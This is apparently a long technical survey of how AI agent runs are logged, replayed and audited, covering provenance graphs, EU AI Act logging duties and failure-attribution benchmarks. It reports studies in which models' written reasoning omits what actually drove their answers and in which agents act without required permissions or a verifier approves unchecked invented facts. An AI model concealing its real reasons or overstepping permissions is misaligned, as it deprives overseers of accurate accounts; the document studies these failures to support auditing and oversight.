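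Without the inputs, the component responsible for a failure is easier to identify than the step, probably because an agent's role is often clear from what it writes. Identifying the step depends on knowing what information the agent had at that moment. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures in Who&When, an older collection that holds only the agents' outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of these, a developer could not reliably assign the failure at all.

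Even with the complete trace, the program found the step in only three runs out of ten. It found the step in 26% of runs without the correct answer to the task, and in 33% when it could re-run suspected steps with a corrected input. In Magentic-One's runs, it found 52% of the steps that lay in the last third of the run, but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake often has no visible effect until much later. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are far stronger, so these percentages will probably rise, but even a stronger model can only read inputs that were stored.

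### Spans and provenance graphs

The most common form of record is a tree of spans. A span is one timed operation, with a name, a start, an end and any details the developer attaches, and it can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring tools accept, defines this format. It also lets services pass an identifier along with a request, so that all the spans end up in one trace. In the refund case, the outermost span might last 4.1 seconds and contain the reader (0.9 seconds), the lookup component (0.5) and the writer (2.6), with the database query nested inside the lookup. The tree shows when each operation ran, how long it took and which operation contained it. If a service fails to pass the identifier on, it leaves a separate log, and an investigator has little except timestamps to connect that log to the others.

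A provenance graph shows what came from what. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard, W3C PROV, describes entities (such as an email or a database record), activities (such as a query) and the agents responsible for them, who can be people. An activity uses some entities and generates others, and one entity can derive from another. In the refund case, the query used the order number and generated the order record. The sentence "Order 5521 is dated 2 May" derives from that record, and the refusal derives from the sentence. Following the links back from the refusal leads to the dispatch date in two steps. PROV-AGENT (2025) extends the standard to agents built on language models, with entries for prompts, responses, decisions and tool calls.

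These descriptions of the standards follow *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works. Its central distinction is between what influenced a result and what supports it. The date 2 May influenced the refusal but does not support it, because the shop's rule counts from delivery. The customer's email supports a refund, but its one decisive fact never reached the writer. A log that lists both merely as "sources" would hide the error.

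The two relations also need different evidence. Software can log directly that a step used a document or generated a message. To establish support, a person or a model has to compare the contents and make a judgement. To establish that a step depended on something, meaning that changing it would have changed the step, someone usually has to make the change and re-run the step, or track how the information flowed. Wang and colleagues point out that more detailed logging establishes neither support nor dependence. They advise anyone building an agent for later audit to log each step rather than every token, and to devote the remaining resources to the ability to re-run steps and a procedure for judging support. Given TraceElephant's results, the log of each step must also include the whole input.

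The survey names three gaps:

1. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses of it, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions.
2. None of the 25 entries in the survey's catalogue of benchmarks tests the complete chain from evidence and tool results through memory to the final answer and the repair of errors.
3. Descriptions of these systems rarely report any protection of the record against tampering.

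Wang and colleagues found the 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and nobody outside the team checked their coding. They accept that the gaps apply to the works they reached, but not necessarily to the whole field.

### Time order and dependence

Readers of a log in time order are tempted to treat each step as a consequence of the one before. Suppose the shop's system had also checked the kettle stock between steps 2 and 3. The stock check would appear directly above the refusal, although the two were unrelated, and the relevant email would be further away. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave "came after" out of their list of relations for this reason.

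In *AGENTTRAILS*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) try to recover the missing links from an ordinary log after the run. Their program first collects identifying strings from each tool's output, such as file names, web addresses and record numbers. If one of these strings appears in the arguments of a later call, the program links the earlier output to that call. It then looks for weaker signs of a link, such as a shared search term or column name, and stores these only as candidates. Finally, a language model proposes corrections to the graph, and the program rejects any that refer to nonexistent steps or would make a link run backwards in time. The program labels exact matches, candidates and the model's corrections separately, so a reader can see the basis for each link.

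For a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom, the graph showed that several independent quantities were used to calculate one constant, which two later calculations used. The log contained all of these steps, but their order made it hard to see which steps depended on which.

To test how accurate the links are, Wu and colleagues annotated ten traces by hand, marking 234 dependencies. They call the preliminary results promising but give no figures, so it is still unknown how many real links the program misses and how many false ones it adds. The method should work well for a string like "5521" and badly for a common value like "2", which can recur by coincidence. More accurate matching would not help it reveal omitted information. For example, the shop's reader dropped the delivery date, so no later step contains it, and a graph built from reused strings has no link that would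 point to the omission.

### Events outside the agent's log

Suppose the shop's database tool could not reach the live database and, without reporting this, opened an old copy on disk made before the kettle arrived. The agent's log would show a successful query with a blank delivery date. Only the operating system, which manages programs, files and network connections, could have recorded which file the tool opened. But its record would show only that some process read some file, with no mention of the refund or the agent.

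*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) records both levels and joins them in one graph. Joining them by timestamp alone is risky, because two agents may start similar programs at the same moment, and the graph could then attribute one agent's actions to the other. For each command in an agent's log, ExecWeave therefore searches a window of at most three seconds for matching processes. It draws a link only if exactly one process matches, and labels that link as inferred, not causal.

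This rule prevents guessing between visible candidates but fails when the right candidate is missing. In a test in which Wong and Chen removed the true process and left one lookalike, the program could link the command to the lookalike. Missing processes are common, because the portable version of the collector does not watch continuously but takes snapshots at intervals. Wong and Chen started short-lived processes 30 times under each of several settings and counted how often the collector noticed them:

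| Typical lifetime of the process | Interval between snapshots | Processes noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

An event missing from such a record may therefore still have happened, and its absence is only weak evidence that it did not. A second version, for Linux, follows each process's requests to the operating system and can identify which process opened which file, which the portable version's file monitoring cannot do.

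The portable collector also slowed the programs considerably, raising the running time of three test workloads by a median of 409%, 85% and 62%. The shortest workload had the largest percentage increase, from about 0.09 to 0.47 seconds, while the longest went from 4.1 to 6.7 seconds. The workloads did little except handle files and start other programs. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model's reply would probably slow down less, but Wong and Chen did not measure that. They ran the whole system once on a real team of agents with a local model, and the two levels were linked correctly. All the measurements were made on Linux.

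Neither version can record what happens outside the local machine. If the shop's database belonged to another company, the shop could record its request and the answer, but not which copy of the data the other company had read.

### A model's stated reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the trace usually includes this reasoning. Wang and colleagues classify it as a declaration, their weakest grade of evidence, because the model produced the text and nobody observed the computation behind the action. An investigator can easily mistake the text for the cause of the action, but a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions.

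In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models test questions with and without a hint at the answer, and picked out the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the models in use now, but the method still applies. The researchers knew that the hint mattered because they had compared runs with and without it, and they could not have learned this by reading a single trace.

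Stated reasons are still worth storing because they often suggest where to look, especially when they contain an obvious misreading such as "the kettle arrived on 2 May". The record should label them as the model's own statements and keep them separate from what the software observed.

### Storage, privacy and tampering

Complete inputs take up much more space than outputs, because an agent usually receives the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose an agent calls its model 30 times, close to the average for Magentic-One's runs in TraceElephant, and each call adds 2,000 tokens. The new text is 60,000 tokens, but the 30 inputs total 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 30) = 930,000, most of it repeated. ExecWeave can store a piece of content once, under its fingerprint, and refer to the fingerprint wherever the content recurs. If a system does this for each message instead of each complete input,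 storage grows roughly in proportion to the new text.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with a complete record. Inputs contain customers' emails, passwords pasted into messages, and confidential files. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using public test tasks and a browser without personal data, and they checked every trace by hand before release. A company with real customers can't keep personal data out of its runs or check every trace by hand. ExecWeave's connections to agent frameworks store only metadata by default, which protects customers but leaves out the inputs. In TraceElephant, removing inputs lowered step accuracy by 11 points. A reasonable compromise is to keep full inputs for a limited time, under strict access, and to delete them early only if the run is unlikely to matter.

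An auditor has more reason to worry about forgery than a developer reading her own logs, because the company under examination usually holds the record. ExecWeave stores a list of fingerprints with each run, which exposes later changes to the files. Wong and Chen warn that someone who can write to both the files and the list can change both. A common remedy is to include the previous entry's fingerprint in each entry and regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside party. Removing or reordering entries made before a deposit would then break the chain leading to the deposited fingerprint.

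Wang and colleagues suggest that protecting only the structure of a trace in this way (its entries, links and order) may be enough to detect deletions without revealing the contents. This would ease the conflict with privacy, since the company could erase a customer's email and keep its fingerprint. Short values such as order numbers need more care, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of all possible values and compare them. No such method makes the record true, so if the lookup component wrongly wrote "dated 2 May", even a perfectly protected log will preserve the mistake.

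### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes of the logs: to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to monitor the system after its sale, and to let the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers.

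None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation postponed them, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so a bank's loan model falls under the earlier date. Annex I refers to existing product laws, including the one on medical devices, so software that reads heart recordings may fall under the later date. The delivery planner probably falls under neither.

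The amendment in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* moves most of the requirements for AI in machines into the EU's machinery regulation. The list of requirements that the European Commission must carry over includes those of Articles 12 and 19, but not the deployers' duty in Article 26.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log, and advises choosing it based on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. Remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, is an exception. Article 12 lists minimum contents for these logs, including the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging that was still a draft in 2025, should give engineers more detail.

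*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions do not satisfy the Act where people and systems work together, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor handovers or supervision that nobody carried out. If a clerk had approved the kettle refusal, for example, it would matter whether she had opened the customer's email or only read the writer's draft. The Act's wording, "events relevant for" the listed purposes, allows this reading but does not require it.

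The six months are a minimum, and the required period depends on the system's purpose. A bank whose customers can contest a loan decision for two years has good reason to keep the logs at least that long.

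## Running a recorded case again

With a complete record, an investigator can run a case again as well as read it. This technique, record and replay, comes from debugging. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, describe rr, a debugger that began as a project at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It relies on the fact that processors are mostly deterministic: given the same memory contents and instructions, they compute the same result. A recorder therefore only has to store what the processor can't recompute. The procedure has three steps:

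1. Draw a boundary around the part of the system to rerun, and mark every point where something unpredictable enters, such as a model's reply, a network response, the time on the clock or a random draw.
2. During the original run, store what comes in at each marked point, in order.
3. Later, start the same code from the same initial state. Whenever it reaches a marked point, give it the stored value instead of a new one.

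If the recording covers everything unpredictable, the code inside the boundary repeats every step exactly. The debugging tool rr draws the boundary between a program and the operating system. During a replay, the program does not open its files again, because rr puts into memory what the operating system put there the first time. Some programs have several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side, and the result can depend on which thread reaches a piece of data first. rr therefore runs one thread at a time and records when it switches. Recording and replay each take less than twice the normal time for programs such as Firefox, but highly parallel programs slow down much more.

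Replay tools for agents usually record the results of model and tool calls and rerun the code around them. In the kettle case, a replay would run the shop's code again with the stored model replies and database record. It would produce the same refusal even if someone had since corrected the order in the database. An engineer could also pause the replay at the lookup step and inspect values that were not logged, because the replay recomputes them.

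Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, records an agent's network traffic through a relay program and replays it with the network cut off. All 250 test replays were faithful. Such a relay cannot intercept clock readings or random draws on the agent's own machine, so those must be marked separately.

Suppose the shop forgot to mark the clock. In a replay on 20 July, the request to the writer would contain that date instead of 5 June, and no stored reply would match it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a replay needs an explicit rule for such unmatched calls. The system in Nakajima (2026), *The Log is the Agent*, has two modes. Permissive mode sends the new request to the model and continues, which is useful when somebody has changed a prompt on purpose. Strict mode compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference,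 which here would lead the engineer to the clock.

### Three standards of repetition

An exact replay shows how the code handled the replies it received, but not whether the model would give those replies again. That requires fresh runs and a different standard of success. Three standards are in use:

| What has to be the same | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Every step, bit for bit | How did this run get from its inputs to its result? |
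| The distribution of outcomes, meaning how often each one occurs | How often does the system do this, and has a change made it more or less frequent? |
| The state at the points that matter to the process | Can the next stage of work use this result? |

A single rerun is weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 runs in which teams of agents had succeeded at web tasks, three times each at temperature 0. Of the 162 new runs, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 cases failed at least once. The tasks were hard (the teams had failed 536 of their 600 original runs), so some of the original successes were probably lucky. Similarly, if a developer changes a prompt and a failed case then succeeds on one rerun, the success may be due to luck rather than the change.

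Estimating an error rate often takes more runs than people expect. If the shop's system wrongly refuses a refund in 3 of 10 fresh runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about 11% to 60%. With 30 errors in 100 runs, it is about 22% to 40%. Each run can cost up to a dollar in model calls. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether an update has made an agent worse, reduces the cost with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

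### Different paths to the same state

Mandl and colleagues defend the third standard with their list of the properties that the next stage of work uses. They let a model vary freely between two controlled states and treat everything it produces in between as provisional. The result becomes official only if it passes an exit check whose conditions people set before the run.

In an example from Mandl and colleagues, a coding agent has to make a payment service reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). Two runs write the validation differently but pass every test, so they count as equivalent. Another run uses a library that is not on the approved list, and the exit check rejects it even though its code may work. The requirement does not mention lowercase IBANs, so one version could accept them and another refuse them, and the exit check would pass both. Mandl and colleagues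 concede that the approach is only as good as the list of properties, and they have not tested it empirically.

An agent can reach the right outcome and still break rules along the way, as *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) shows. It contains 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for instance by ordering a walker. Its software checks whether each action had the necessary permission and evidence, and whether it broke an explicit prohibition. Across 14 models, 921 of 1,974 runs reached all the required outcomes, but 254 of these (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a necessary permission. Checking only the outcomes would count all 921 runs as successes, even though a violation such as sending a patient's records to the wrong party can't be undone.

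Mandl and colleagues answer this by requiring a check before any irreversible external effect. Consent could also go on the list of properties. The argument still holds with these additions, but it supports a narrower claim, that different paths are harmless if the process can discard or undo every provisional step and nobody is owed a particular procedure.

When an agent repeats a task, changes in the sequence of tools it calls are a better warning sign of error than changes in the arguments it gives them. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2025 or earlier ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with simulated tools. Where a model called nearly the same tools in the same order each time, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where the sequence varied more. Variation in the arguments, such as the wording of a search, had no significant relation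 to correctness. Vague tasks may cause both varied sequences and errors, so the result doesn't show that a changed sequence causes failure.

### Replaying some parts while new code runs in others

A replay that takes every result from the record cannot test a repaired tool, because the tool never runs. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) present a system that takes some results from the record and runs new code at the other points, a method they call cut-point replay.

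Developers mark each model call, tool call and routing decision with one line of code. Every time the agent passes a mark, Chronicle stores the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers these entries, so the third model call in a replay receives the third stored reply. If the new code makes more or fewer calls at a replayed point than the original did, the replay stops with an error.

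In one of the six recorded failures, a request for about $1,000 of shares led the order tool to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, because it treated the dollar amount as a number of shares. The repaired tool limits the value of an order. In the test, Chronicle supplies the first model reply from the record and runs the order tool with the recorded arguments. The test fails with the old tool, which sells the shares, and passes with the repaired one, which rejects the order. If the test also took the tool's result from the record, it would show the sale with either tool.

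The other five failures are a refund whose amount came from the order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In all six cases, the tests gave the correct result for the faulty code, the repair and a harmless edit. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, so this shows that the mechanism works, but not how many faults it would find elsewhere.

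A harder test used 192 altered copies of the repaired tools, each with one small change. The cut-point tests flagged 51. Another 110 made the same decision as the correct tool on the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have caught them. The remaining 31 differed only in output details that the tests deliberately ignore. The tests caught every copy that let the recorded unsafe action through, but a recording of one trade can't show how the tool handles others.

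Recording adds a median of 23 microseconds each time the agent passes a mark, which is 0.008% of a 300-millisecond model call. With a small model on a laptop, where each call took about three seconds, recording made no detectable difference.

The evidence is limited mainly because a fixed program simulated the model calls in all six cases. The 20 identical replays of each case therefore don't show how well the method works with a real provider. The tests also ran each agent's second model call live. With a real model, that call would cost money and its reply could vary. The recorded reply could not be used instead, because it followed a completed sale and makes no sense after a refusal. The verdict on the order tool would still stand, because it depends only on earlier steps. In general, recorded replies are safe to use only until the live code produces something different from the record.

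Chronicle also misses some faults in the replay itself. Its count does not detect calls that happen in a different order, and an unmarked call runs live without warning. A function that reads a clock or a database may give a different result even with the same recorded input. Live tools make real changes, so a test of the deletion tool should run on a disposable copy of the files.

### Resuming from the middle

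To find out what a system would do from a particular step, an investigator can replay the recorded run up to that step and then let the model and tools continue live. Luan and colleagues did this for all 536 failed runs. The same failure recurred in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when they reran the whole task. In most cases they could replay only two or three steps before the failure, and the recurrence rate was about 10 percentage points higher than with a full rerun. Where they could replay at least nine steps, it was 26 points higher. The replayed steps always matched the record exactly, but the live part could vary. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because it had received too many requests.

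Loading a snapshot, a saved copy of the system's state, avoids rerunning the earlier steps. It works only if the snapshot contains everything that affects what happens next. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured whether their own snapshots met this condition.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a test environment whose tools fail at random in 5% or 20% of calls. A fixed script replaced the model, made the correct calls and retried those that failed. They saved the state at 24 points in different tasks, loaded each snapshot into a new process with the same seed as the original, and let the script continue. They then compared the pattern of successful and failed calls, the final state and the final grade with those of the live run.

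| Comparison | States that differed, 5% failure rate | States that differed, 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and replay of the earlier steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and restored snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and snapshot that includes the position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

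The original snapshots contained the tasks, messages and counters, but not the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Suppose the seed produces 0.61, 0.83 and then 0.12, and a call fails if its number is below 0.20. The live run has used two numbers when somebody takes the snapshot, so its next call gets 0.12 and fails. A restored copy begins the sequence again, so the same call gets 0.61 and succeeds. Replaying the earlier steps avoids this mismatch because the replay uses the same two numbers.

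Every restored copy begins with 0.61, so the copies agree exactly and are all wrong. Comparing them cannot reveal the fault, because they all lack the same piece of information. Fixing the seed, normally good practice, helped hide the fault. In a separate experiment without a fixed seed, the five copies disagreed in 17 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 22 at the higher one.

The final grade was the same in every comparison because the script kept retrying until its calls succeeded. That is enough if only the finished task matters, but someone trying to explain why a particular call failed would see a different sequence of events. An agent with a real model might react to a failed call by choosing another plan, and the experiment doesn't show how much such differences would change its behaviour.

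Pakhomov and Nijkamp found another silent fault in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. After they restored its database files, the program kept using old data held in memory and raised no error. They noticed the fault only because the fingerprint of the restored state did not match that of the saved one.

### Measuring whether a replay is faithful

Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask researchers to publish a replay certificate, which reports the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when both continue in the same fixed way. The reference must be the live run or a separate reconstruction from the recorded steps, since another copy of the same snapshot may share its faults. Researchers should set the required rate before measuring and choose a standard of agreement that suits their question. Explaining one path requires exact agreement, while a claim about how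 often something happens requires only matching distributions.

They should also show that the comparison can detect a difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp altered single fields in their saved states, and their fingerprint check caught all 45 changes. But the check could not have caught the missing random stream, because the saved states had no field for it.

A certificate covers only the conditions of the test. Even if the 24 states had been a random sample, finding no differences would be consistent with a true difference rate of up to 14%. An agent that used other tools might also depend on state that the script never touched. None of the earlier methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed reports a measured certificate, although Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, proposes reporting how often replayed actions match.

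### When a hosted model will not repeat itself

A customer usually can't remove causes of variation, such as batch-dependent arithmetic, from somebody else's server. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seed, at temperature 1, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls exactly. The hosted sample is tiny. The provider may also have ignored the seed, but a customer would face the same problem either way.

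Stored replies are enough to answer questions about a past run. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents, does not claim to repeat remote model calls exactly. It offers several kinds of replay and states what each one guarantees, so a reader can tell whether a case was run again with stored replies or its record was only inspected.

Finding out what the system tends to do requires many fresh runs from the same point and a comparison group. Suppose the shop wants to show that its restored refund cases behave like live ones, and decides beforehand that the refusal rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points. If both rates are near 30%, 100 runs in each group leave an uncertainty of about 13 points either way in the difference between them. Even if the observed rates were equal, the shop would need about 650 runs in each group to reduce that uncertainty to 5 points.

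The provider might change the model during such a long test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an inexpensive check that sends the model one token, requests one token back and compares the probabilities with earlier ones. It detected changes as small as a single step of further training, but it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. The test in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also uses the first token of a reply and is designed for customers with no special access. Alternating the two groups of runs also gives some protection, because a change in the model then affects both groups.

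To investigate the agent's own code, a developer can replace the hosted model with a local one that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Shah observed that such a model replays exactly. Exact replay makes faults in the code easier to study, but it gives no evidence about how the hosted model behaves.

Some processes can be audited without being run again. For these, Mandl and colleagues propose recording the task's settings, the starting state, the path taken, the results of the exit check and the accepted state, so that an auditor can reconstruct why the process accepted a result.

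## Naming the responsible component from the record

A developer who can replay a failed run still has to decide which step to examine first. Failure attribution means naming the component and the step responsible for the failure. Developers can do this by hand, but a trace may contain dozens of long steps, so they increasingly give the trace to a language model, called a judge, and ask for the component's name and the step number.

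Researchers test judges on benchmarks of failed runs, each labelled with the answer treated as correct. A judge's score is the share of labels it matches. The score is therefore only as meaningful as the labels, and different benchmarks label different things.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

The goal in Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that started this line of research, is to find the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this as a formula in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. Let Δ(i, t) be 1 if the run would have succeeded with agent i's action at step t corrected, and 0 otherwise. The root cause is the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which Δ(i, t) = 1.

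Others look for the step at which failure became unavoidable. Huo and colleagues frame diagnosis this way, and so did the annotators of TraceElephant. The two definitions often lead to the same step, but they can lead to different ones when one component is supposed to check another.

Suppose three agents prepare a briefing about a town. At step 3, the researcher finds no source for the year a bridge opened and invents 1912, though the town archive gives 1921. At step 4, the writer puts the invented date into the text. At step 5, the verifier, which is instructed to compare every date with the archive, approves the text without opening the archive, and the software sends it to the client.

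Correcting the researcher's error at step 3 would have led to success. So would correcting the verifier's error at step 5, because the verifier would then have sent the text back. Under Who&When's definition the earlier step counts, so the researcher is responsible. Under the other definition the verifier is responsible, because failure was still avoidable after step 3 and became unavoidable only when the verifier did not send the text back.

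"Unavoidable" can also be a matter of degree. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restart an agent from intermediate points of a failed run and estimate how likely it still is to succeed. If the briefing team succeeds in 90% of restarts from just before the invention, 70% from just after it and none after the approval, then the invention lowered the chance of success by 20 percentage points and the approval lowered it by 70. With a verifier that caught only one invented date in ten, the figures would be about 90%, 10% and 0%. The researcher would then be responsible for most of the drop, although the approval would still be the point of no return.

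A developer may well want both answers, because the researcher and the verifier need different repairs. But treating the definitions as interchangeable causes problems. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests a method on Who&When, its successor and TraceElephant, and describes the target throughout as the step where failure becomes unrecoverable, although Who&When defined it differently. Other collections label different targets. *DCFA* (2026) contrasts the decisive error with the mistakes that set off a cascade, which AgentErrorBench labels, and with all the errors in a run, which TRAIL labels.

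### How a judge searches the trace

Both definitions depend on what would have happened if a step had gone differently, which no trace records. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) acknowledges that a judge that only reads the log approximates the test by reasoning about what would have happened.

The simplest procedure is to give the judge the whole trace at once. The judge can then connect an early mistake with its later consequences, but it has to find the mistake among a lot of irrelevant text.

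In the step-by-step procedure, the software shows the judge the first step, then the first two, and so on. The judge decides each time whether the decisive error has occurred, and the search stops at the first yes, so a single false alarm ends it. If a judge wrongly stops at 3% of sound steps, it will reach an error at step 30 only about 41% of the time.

In halving, a judge is asked whether the error lies in the first or second half of the trace, and the chosen half is divided again until one step remains. A run of 64 steps needs only six questions, but one wrong answer eliminates the faulty step for good. A judge that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, finds the faulty step in 53% of such runs.

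These procedures treat the trace as one long text. CHIEF, the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues, first builds a dependency graph:

1. A language model divides the run into subtasks and sorts each agent's part into what it observed, thought, did and obtained. It then links steps that pass data to each other.
2. For each subtask, the model writes down the goal, the preconditions, the evidence to check and the criteria for success.
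3. Starting from the last subtask, it compares the results with these criteria and narrows the search from subtasks to agents to steps.
4. It screens the suspects. A step that received sound input and produced a bad result keeps the blame, while a step that received bad input passes it back to the source. An error that a later step repaired drops out.

Under a separate rule for loops, the planning agent is responsible if it keeps giving the same order despite error messages, and the executing agent is responsible if it still fails after the planning agent changes the plan.

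The CHIEF paper gives the example of a search limited to a five-minute walk. The orchestrator noted the limit at step 14, the web-browsing agent ignored it at step 16, and the violation became visible at step 19. It is hard to tell from the log whether the orchestrator should have passed the limit on more clearly or the browsing agent should have noticed it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes the general problem that one invented fact or misrouted message can spread through several rounds of interaction until its origin is obscure.

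CHIEF correctly identified the responsible agent in 77.6% of Who&When's hand-crafted runs and the responsible step in 29.3%. In the algorithm-generated runs, the figures were 76.8% and 52.0%. In its last phase, called counterfactual attribution, a model judges from the graph whether an error was reversible, without rerunning anything. The method also draws on worked solutions from GAIA and AssistantBench, the collections that supplied Who&When's tasks, so it will probably help developers less with tasks unlike those.

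Another approach is to train a model to identify the responsible component. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced labelled failures by changing steps in failed runs and replaying them, and by inserting faults with a program. They used this data to train a model through reinforcement learning. The model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Existing teams of agents performed 4.8% to 14.2% better when they received its feedback. This improvement is more persuasive than the benchmark score because it does not depend on anybody's labels, though feedback can be useful without naming exactly the right step.

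### Who&When and Who&When Pro

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of the runs, 126 come from teams assembled by an algorithm and average nine steps, while 58 come from hand-crafted teams and average 29 steps. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best results in the original tests were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

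Newer models do much better without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked current models to name the responsible step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the shorter runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the longer ones. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the longer runs. The percentages imply test sets of only 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, so one model often leads another by only a run or two.

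Who&When was a weak basis for fine comparisons because it had 184 runs and its labels rested on expert opinion. *Who&When Pro* (2026), by Liu, Xi and colleagues, produces its labels by experiment instead. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, then causes an error there by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt. The system then continues on its own, and *Who&When Pro* keeps the run only if it now fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains.

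The result is 12,326 failed runs on tasks from 26 older benchmarks. The runs cover text, images and video, use 15 frameworks for building agents, and include 18 kinds of error. Each run has a label for the agent, the step and the kind of error.

These labels are more reliable than an annotator's guess, because the developers know where they put the error. The injected error may still not be the cause of a failure, because the system runs live after the injection and some runs might have failed anyway. In the briefing example, if the developers had injected the invented date, this method would label the researcher as responsible, and a judge that chose the verifier would score zero.

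Recent scores on *Who&When Pro* vary with the part of the benchmark and the wording of the prompt. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three judges on 311 runs, each 30 steps long, of ALFAgent, an agent that fetches and places household objects in a text game. GPT-4.1 named the right step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and OpenAI's o3 in 56.3%. With the benchmark's own prompt, which also asks for the agent and the kind of error, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 named the right step in about 51% of runs. They got all three answers right in only 25.1% and 22.8% of runs, respectively.

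*CoEvo-RSI* excludes single-agent runs on the grounds that attribution in them is nearly saturated. This claim is hard to reconcile with the ALFAgent scores unless it refers mainly to naming the responsible agent, which is trivial when there is only one, or to more specialised methods.

### Rules that never read the run

Whether 50% is good depends on how well one can do without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares judges and other methods with rules that always name the first, the middle or the last step. Most of its runs come from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

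| Failed runs | Number | Best position rule | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of a method that uses the run's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop, Llama 8B | 110 | Last | 96% | 12% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B | 34 | Last | 88% | 53% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | 39 | Last | 67% | 31% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen 7B | 47 | Last | 15% | 32% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126 | First | 16% | 30% |
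| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 | Last | 12% | 17% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 120 | Middle | 5% | 3% |

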